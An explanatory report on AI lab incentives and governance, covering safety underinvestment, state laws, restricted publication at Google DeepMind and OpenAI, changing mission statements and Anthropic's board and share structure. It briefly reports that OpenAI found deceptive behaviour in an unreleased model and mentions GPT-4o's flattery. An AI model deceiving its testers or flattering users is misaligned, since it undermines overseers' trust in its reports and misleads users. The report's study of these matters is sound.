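Frameworks that focus on public releases can miss models a lab uses only internally. Anthropic's report mentions an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than its best public model and has not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company now requires a model to pass an alignment test before its own staff can use it. In November, OpenAI let METR and three other organizations begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts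 of interest and publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

### Why a lab may spend too little on safety

A lab can underinvest in safety even when it has no launch date to meet. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency faces the fines or damage to its reputation. The provider faces neither directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

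Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety training. The provider's training data helps every agency, while an agency's own data helps only that agency but fits its needs better. If the provider supplies *n* units and an agency adds *k*, the agency's model has a safety level of *k* + *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's data carries over. Each agency wants a safety level that depends on how much accidents cost it, and buys enough data to make up any shortfall left by the provider.

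Every unit from the provider therefore saves all the agencies money. The provider gets back only part of that saving because it has to bargain with each agency over the fee. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented numbers. Ten agencies each want a safety level of 8, ρ is one half, and every unit costs 1 except the provider's first, which is free.

| | Best for everyone's combined profit | Provider keeps half of the saving |
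|---|---|---|
| Units from the provider | 25 | 6.25 |
| Value of these to each agency | 5 | 2.5 |
| Units that each agency adds | 3 | 5.5 |
| Safety level of each agency's model | 8 | 8 |
| Total cost | 54 | 60.25 |

The provider supplies only a quarter of the best amount. In this example the agencies make up the difference, so the result is wasteful rather than dangerous. If the agencies add nothing, a provider with little bargaining power leaves the product less safe. The problem is worse when the provider charges by use instead of charging a flat subscription, because a higher price per use hurts the agency more than it helps the provider. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use.

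In the model, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, since each hopes to take customers from the others. But competition also reduces their profits and can lower the total amount they invest. A legal minimum for safety never reduces investment, though a very strict one could make the provider leave the market.

Tsoy's model has a single provider, so it can't represent a race between labs to release first. It also covers only everyday errors. Trout (2025) addresses both races and catastrophes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that safety research has high upfront costs and benefits rivals without their paying for it, while a race for market share pulls money towards capability. Market discipline works much better for accidents that hurt a company's own customers than for those that hurt other people. Trout favours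 compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. He works for a company that underwrites AI and so has an interest in that conclusion, but his account of the problem doesn't depend on insurance being the right remedy.

### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls should monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers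 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The reported terms set no minimum time for testing. An auditor could still make a difference by recording that a lab had skipped a control to meet a release date, if the board committee was willing to act on it.

State laws are more specific. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, so delays like those of 2024 and 2025 would now break the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first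 state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law requires a lab to follow its own safety framework but lets the lab decide what the framework promises. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives its lawyers a motive to promise less. OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes, and its older framework still sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

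## What labs study and what they publish

California's SB 53 requires certain safety documents from large developers but otherwise leaves them free to decide which research findings to share. A lab with products to sell has commercial reasons to withhold some findings. A new training method is worth more while competitors don't have it, and a study that makes the product look bad can reduce sales or help someone who is suing the company. A lab can also choose not to study a harm it would rather not document, which is the hardest of these effects to detect because there is no unpublished paper to find.

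### Which harms companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). It draws on 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. It excludes system cards, the documents in which labs report their tests of a particular model.

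The safety and reliability papers were selected in two steps. A keyword search kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", which removed about half. An OpenAI language model then checked the remaining papers, kept 1,178, and assigned each to one of eight categories: alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy, the safety of AI agents, and risks after release. Institutions shared credit for joint papers, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper.

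Safety as a whole made up 16 percent of the companies' papers, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. But the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, while university researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias. The companies' choices also have more influence on the field, because their papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

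Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for eight subjects that matter once people use a product. These subjects accounted for about 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The rates below are their counts divided by the 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers they compared.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
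|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Nearly all of the companies' shortfall is in medicine, misinformation and finance. Universities with hospitals and business schools would be expected to publish more on medicine and finance anyway. Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction are the harms most closely tied to keeping people on a chatbot, and companies published on them almost as often as universities, though both did so very rarely. Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did. This fits a commercial motive, since customers complain about wrong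 answers, but accuracy also serves users.

The counts are small, and the method probably missed some relevant work. Strauss and colleagues found no company paper on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots, although OpenAI and MIT studied that in their research on heavy ChatGPT users. Leaving out system cards also makes companies look less interested in bias than they are. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven American and Chinese model families and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start. Companies may test for bias without writing papers about it.

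Researchers outside companies also neglect some harms. Among about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on threats to users' thinking and mental health. Two dealt with addiction, and none dealt with deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 94 percent relied on automated metrics.

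Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for this pattern, and only one is companies' economic interest. Developers have to deal with harms the law already covers. Some harms are easy to spot in a single answer, while dependence develops over months. Researchers under pressure to publish choose problems on which they expect quick progress. Academics also tend to follow industry, which has the money, the chips and much of the talent. If that is right, universities are a poor control group, because their lack of research on addiction could partly reflect the companies' influence.

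Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. A researcher who expects a future system to escape human control has good reason to study alignment instead of hospital software, even at a lab with no customers. Universities face a further obstacle because companies keep the records of how people use their products and seldom publish studies of harm based on them. Strauss and colleagues consider this a rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. They propose giving approved academics limited samples of the data and auditors deeper access, with legal protection for companies that take part.

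### What a count of publications can measure

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure the balance between safety and other research at three labs. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini model estimated, from the titles alone, the chance that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. A statistical model then estimated a trend for each lab. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

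The post concludes that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might therefore rank them equally, despite Anthropic's stronger reputation for safety. But the post acknowledges that it counts a short announcement the same as a year's work, and that Anthropic's trend could mean only that the people behind products like Claude Code had more to announce. The count also seems to have missed the many safety findings that Anthropic puts on a separate alignment site. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science unrelated to Gemini, which lowers its safety share.

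A more basic objection to relying on publication counts is that labs publish little of the work that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab completes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects every year. In the first year it publishes 20 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects, so safety makes up 29 percent of its publications. The next year it publishes only 8 capability projects and again publishes 8 safety projects. Safety's share of publications rises to 50 percent, though safety projects are still 10 percent of the lab's work.

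Publications probably overstate the share of research that most labs devote to safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement from a scientific conference, points out that some safety advances give a developer little competitive edge, so it has reason to share them, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The same objection applies to the 16 percent that Strauss and colleagues found. Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute is a more direct measure of effort.

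Publication counts are more useful for judging what other people can learn from a lab. They suggest that labs have become less open, but the decline began before chatbots made much money. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of papers at five AI conferences with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since. The remaining industry papers document their methods better than academic ones do, perhaps because companies now release mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers had dropped 14 percent since 2020, but that other researchers cited such work more.

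### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper based its report on seven current and former researchers, who said the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers now needed more approvals, and managers could hold strategically important ones for up to six months.

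The company stopped other papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers that revealed sensitive details of Gemini, comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors, and some papers on the weaknesses of other companies' models, which managers feared would appear hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as the competitor whose weaknesses went unpublished.

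Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. One current researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Another person told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and some people left because of it. Limits on publishing can therefore also affect what the lab studies, since scientists who want to publish will avoid restricted subjects or leave.

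Google DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academia, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain. The reply and the complaints could both be true, because a lab can publish hundreds of harmless papers and hold back the few that matter most to competitors. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, before the press reported the rules. Output also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities, so part of the drop may have another cause.

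This case nearly meets the test for a change driven by revenue. Several insiders cited competitive advantage as the reason, and neither a new scientific judgment nor ordinary growth explains why a company would suppress an unflattering comparison. The case lacks a specific sales goal or promise to investors. A lab that wanted only prestige might also hide results in which it came second, but the researchers described a company that had come to care more about its product.

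### Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, left the company in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Sources told WIRED that he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work, and that at least one other team member had also left.

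ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* mentions that the team had belonged to the AGI Readiness group until shortly before OpenAI broke that group up in October 2024. By the time Cunningham left, the team worked under the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose job is to influence governments and public opinion. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* notes that the team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

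Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the developer putting AI into the world it was also expected to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson said the economists' work covered disruption as well as benefits. OpenAI has since published *The AI jobs transition framework*, which warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". It has also invited outside economists to do what it calls "bold, independent inquiry", with support from its own team. These are real steps, though visiting researchers who rely on a company's data have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

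Cunningham objected to pressure on a team's conclusions, and no one has reported that he lacked chips or staff. The Irish Times nonetheless listed him among the people who left because OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research. No suppressed paper has become public, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI blocked sound work or asked for ordinary revisions.

The link to revenue is also less direct than it looks. A finding that AI can replace office workers might alarm voters and legislators, but it could also make employers more interested in buying AI. If OpenAI did discourage such findings, it was more likely trying to avoid regulation and bad publicity than to increase short-term subscription sales. Cunningham now works at METR, where he studies what AI systems can do.

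### Secrecy for profit and secrecy for security

Some research is dangerous to publish, which gives labs a better argument for secrecy than protecting their profits. Scientists with nothing to sell have withheld results for this reason before. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding results that could have sped up work on an atomic bomb before the American government imposed any secrecy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the later Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons designs by default, as a precedent for official review of risky AI papers before publication.

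*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that where a law would require disclosure, the case for trade secrecy depends on whether it encourages innovation by stopping competitors from copying work they didn't pay for. That could justify keeping a training method private. It is hard to see how it could justify hiding a comparison in which Gemini did worse, since a competitor can't build anything with the score. Security is no better a reason to hide it, provided the published comparison leaves out instructions for causing harm.

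*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly concludes that companies can describe the general dangers of their models without weakening security, especially when other systems have already shown the same dangers, and can give commercially sensitive details to the government in confidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests four levels of disclosure, so that a lab can reveal the evidence for a safety claim without revealing how to build the model.

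Recent talks with outside evaluators show how hard it is to separate trade secrets from safety information. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab could carry its secrets to another. Someone who knew of earlier dealings said that evaluators may need information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

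*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' responses. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports. It generally removes confidential details, and evaluators are allowed to disclose that the cuts were large. Even with that disclosure, readers can't tell whether a cut removed instructions for a cyberattack, a training method or an embarrassing test result.

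An auditor could learn more from a log of every paper researchers submitted for approval. The log would need to record each paper's subject, the decision, the reason for it, who made it, and the length of any delay. Independent experts would then rate each paper on how much it could help an attacker and how much publishing it could cost the company. The invented figures below show what two labs might look like if each had 50 papers in every group.

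| Type of paper | Withheld by a lab concerned with security | Withheld by a lab concerned with profit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and commercially sensitive | 40 | 40 |
| Dangerous but not commercially sensitive | 38 | 6 |
| Harmless but commercially sensitive | 5 | 37 |
| Harmless and not commercially sensitive | 3 | 4 |

The labs treat papers in the top row identically, and much frontier research belongs there. For example, a method that makes a model better at finding software flaws is valuable to both customers and criminals. Readers can distinguish the motives only in the two middle rows, and the comparisons that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked belong in the third row.

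The length of a delay can also help show whether a lab is protecting its business or public security. A lead over competitors fades within months, so a fixed six-month embargo makes commercial sense, but a dangerous method stays dangerous until someone develops a defence. A lab worried about security would wait for that defence before publishing, tell the government or the affected companies early, and hesitate to sell a product with the same dangerous ability.

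Even a complete log would omit papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends registering a study or its analysis plan in advance when the results will help set research priorities. If labs did this for studies of their own products, outsiders could see which ones went unpublished after the results came in.

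## What labs now say their mission is, and who can hold them to it

Outsiders can read how a lab has described its mission over the years, even when the lab chooses not to publish a study. OpenAI's nonprofit had to describe its mission in every annual tax return, and the IRS can use such descriptions to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects nine years of these descriptions. Anthropic, which was never a nonprofit, states its purpose in a certificate it files with Delaware.

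### OpenAI's changing words

The table lists tax filings by the year they cover. It also includes the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018.

| Text | Aim | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 filing | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole | Help the world build safe AI | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018 Charter | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI | Expects to need "substantial resources" |
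| 2021 filing | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | Same as 2016 |
| 2022 and 2023 filings | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same as 2021 | Same as 2016 |
| 2024 filing | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No mention | No mention |

The 2016 filing largely repeated the founding announcement of 2015. OpenAI made its first large cut in the 2018 filing, removing a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Revenue is an unlikely cause, because the company had no product until 2020. OpenAI had also predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

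Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" was missing from OpenAI's 2024 filing when it came out in November 2025, a month after the company's restructuring. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had included the word, but Willison's texts show that OpenAI added it only in 2022. The deletion still matters because every filing from 2016 to 2023 mentioned safe AI in some form and the 2024 one does not.

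The new sentence comes from the Charter, and OpenAI had used it publicly for six years. The company may simply have wanted the same short mission everywhere. That explanation would be more convincing if it had also carried over some of the Charter's language on safety, such as the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI first. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute would find that promise very hard to keep.

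OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and began selling a product in 2020, but the mission statement in its filing for 2023 still described it as unconstrained by any need to make money. Anyone relying on that statement for a warning that this had changed would have waited until November 2025, more than five years after the first product. Investors were pressing for a restructuring in 2024 and may have influenced the removal of the clause, but no document or insider has linked them to it.

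### Anthropic's steadier wording

Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity", according to Willison. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), keeps that purpose almost unchanged. The purpose is broad enough to fit very different rules. For example, Anthropic did not have to amend its certificate when it dropped its promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind.

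Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of an annual series, tries to define success more precisely. It sets five goals:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice backed by law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

These goals describe the state of the world, and Daniela Amodei acknowledges in the foreword that Anthropic directly controls only some of the outcomes. Many of her examples of progress are things that people have done with Claude. The World Health Organization's Africa office, for instance, now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. This is a real benefit, but if useful applications count as progress towards the mission, so does nearly every sale to a useful organization.

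### The case for selling as part of the mission

Labs have developed that idea into a general defence of their businesses. They argue that a lab has to earn money because frontier research costs more than donors will give, and that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models because some dangers appear only in those. They also argue that a lab with a large market share can get lawmakers' attention and set standards that its rivals copy. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic told investors that frontier capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" at the company.

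Sales pay for research, though at OpenAI they cover only part of the cost. Most of this research makes models more capable. Anthropic's published figures roughly imply that its safety work used about $430 million of compute in the third quarter, or 2.5 cents for every dollar of revenue. The estimate leaves out salaries, which are probably a large part of the cost of safety research.

The need for frontier models is harder to dismiss. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, which would make them difficult to study in advance on a small model. But researchers can study a model that nobody sells. OpenAI discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour by testing the model, then decided not to release it. The evaluation group METR has also examined models inside OpenAI without building any of its own. Public use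 reveals some faults that tests miss, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but that would justify a limited release as much as a mass-market product.

Anthropic's safety policy is the best evidence that a lab can influence its rivals. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its own framework that December, and California later required large developers to have such frameworks. Anthropic's sales were then a tiny fraction of what they are now, so the case doesn't show that a lab needs a huge business to influence its rivals. Rivals can also copy looser rules, and OpenAI's exception for competitors' conduct followed a similar one at Anthropic.

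A successful product can also speed up the race that a safety-minded lab hopes to slow. ChatGPT's popularity prompted Google's management to declare a "code red" in December 2022, and Google merged its two main AI labs the following year. OpenAI's success gave Google a reason to hurry, though Google would presumably have built chatbots eventually.

The defence also assumes that a lab will put its mission ahead of sales when the two conflict. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wonders whether labs will loosen their models' safeguards as competition grows, especially from Chinese open models that answer almost anything. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra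 are only partial tests, because the models' dangers could also have harmed the companies.

### Would it justify any sale?

Critics can reply that this defence would justify selling almost any profitable product. If money always helps the mission, a lab could defend gambling software as easily as medical research. OpenAI already defends its advertising partly on the grounds that ads pay for free access.

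A good argument for having a business isn't enough to justify a particular sale. Suppose a lab that spends 2.5 cents of each dollar on safety compute is considering a $100 million contract that would do some harm. The contract would pay for about $2.5 million of safety compute. To justify signing, the lab would have to believe that this compute and any gain in influence outweighed the harm. If demand already exceeded what it could serve, the lab could refuse the contract and sell the same computing power to someone else.

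For the defence to be more than a slogan, some possible evidence has to count against it.

| Question | What would count against the defence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does safety work grow along with revenue? | A falling share for safety over several years | One estimate from Anthropic, for a single week |
| Does the lab give up profitable business? | No refusals except where the product would also hurt the lab | Some delayed or cancelled releases, with mixed motives |
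| Do rivals copy expensive precautions? | Rivals copy only the cheap ones | Many published frameworks, but also shared exceptions |
| Do rules last once they become costly? | The lab weakens them as models approach the limits | Both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened important rules |

The last row is the most troubling for the labs, although both gave reasons other than revenue. A lab could make the defence easier to test by stating in advance what share of its revenue should go to safety research and publishing a list of the business it turned down.

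Anthropic has instead linked its charitable giving to its growth. In October 2026 it committed 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund is meant for uses such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic keeps most mission work, including safety research, inside the company because it considers that work to have "for-profit value" as well.

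At the offer price of $83, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion. The shares are set aside for the public, but the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary that Anthropic controls. The arrangement gives managers another reason to protect the share price. If turning down a line of business cut the price by a tenth, the fund would lose $7 billion, and a director could count that loss as a harm to humanity.

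### A public benefit corporation's duties

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the 2022 sale of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could also have weighed the effect on the public.

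The law requires this balancing but doesn't give the public benefit priority. Delaware's courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. A director could meet that standard while moving most of a lab's compute from basic research to a chatbot. When Anthropic explained its governance, it acknowledged that the legal form permits directors to weigh public interests but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so.

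Only shareholders can sue a company for neglecting the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of it, alone or together. If the company is listed, owning $2 million worth of shares is also enough. Members of the public can't sue, however badly the neglect affects them.

A 2 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $17 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. The same stake in Anthropic would have been worth about $30 billion at its offer price, but since the listing, a group of shareholders has needed only $2 million in stock, or roughly 24,000 shares at that price, to sue. A charity or a few wealthy critics can therefore afford to sue over the company's mission, though the listing also exposed Anthropic to more pressure over sales. Anyone who sued would still have to win under a standard that favours directors, and most shareholders have little reason to demand a sacrifice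 that would lower the value of their shares.

The public benefit corporations that have already gone public, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little precedent for AI labs because they are far smaller and their success is easier to measure than humanity's long-term benefit.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI faces an additional layer of supervision because it began as a charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could have gone to court to stop its restructuring. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose it, on several conditions:

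- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk limits would allow.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
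- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's, who may balance safety against profit. That duty is much less useful for protecting research in general. When an executive refuses compute for a ten-year project in favour of ChatGPT, the decision usually raises no safety issue, so the directors can consider shareholders' interests.

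The Foundation may also struggle to use its powers. After the restructuring, it owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft owned 27 percent, and other investors and employees owned the rest. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls the result a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, points out that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which he says Altman chose.

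The nonprofit's directors had full legal control in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors gave way within days. Those who had pushed for the dismissal then lost their seats. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare this to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop sales of its products in Israeli-controlled territories. The parent company, Unilever, responded by granting a local firm permanent rights to sell there. They argue that in both cases, people appointed to guard a mission ended up damaging it.

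Fried and Reiter count three companies that have tried this kind of arrangement, too few for the comparison to establish a general rule. It suggests that a board's power depends on whether employees will accept its decisions, and employees with shares have a financial interest in growth. Fried thinks removing "safely" from the mission statement matters little as long as the attorneys general still require a focus on safety. He is more worried that OpenAI will ask them to relax their conditions if its structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price.

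### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, more than a quarter of the cash donations it says it received as a nonprofit. In August 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of abandoning the charitable mission and enriching themselves. He alleged a breach of charitable trust, the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so a ruling that weakened OpenAI would have helped his business.

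Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. They stopped at that first question on the verdict form and never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on 18 May and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal might struggle, according to Fortune (2026).

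So nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. Donors had three years to sue, but because OpenAI changed gradually between 2019 and 2025, they had little proof of harm at the start and could miss the deadline by waiting for more. The attorneys general are better placed to act because they can enforce specific promises and don't need to show that an old donation came with conditions.

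### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought the law on public benefit corporations was too weak by itself. The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and the trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a design in which the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, and later a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust also receives advance notice of certain major decisions.

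The board now has seven seats.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to an appointment or removal |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1 percent of the votes |

The Trust's majority depends on the fourth seat, and Ortutay reports that Anthropic expects its founders to control the nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Trust's power over the board has therefore given the founders a way to limit that power. Gadinis adds that the trustees can't make everyday decisions. If they disagree with the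 directors, they have to remove them, and they may not be able to remove a majority.

The founders' 50.1 percent comes from a single Class F share, which they hold jointly through a company. It applies to most shareholder votes, except the election of the Trust's directors. The share pays nothing, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

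This control gives the founders more freedom to protect unprofitable research than managers of most listed companies have. But if the founders prefer growth, public shareholders can't force them to keep to the mission. Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but each would still have about $4 billion left, and a higher share price would increase the amount they could give away.

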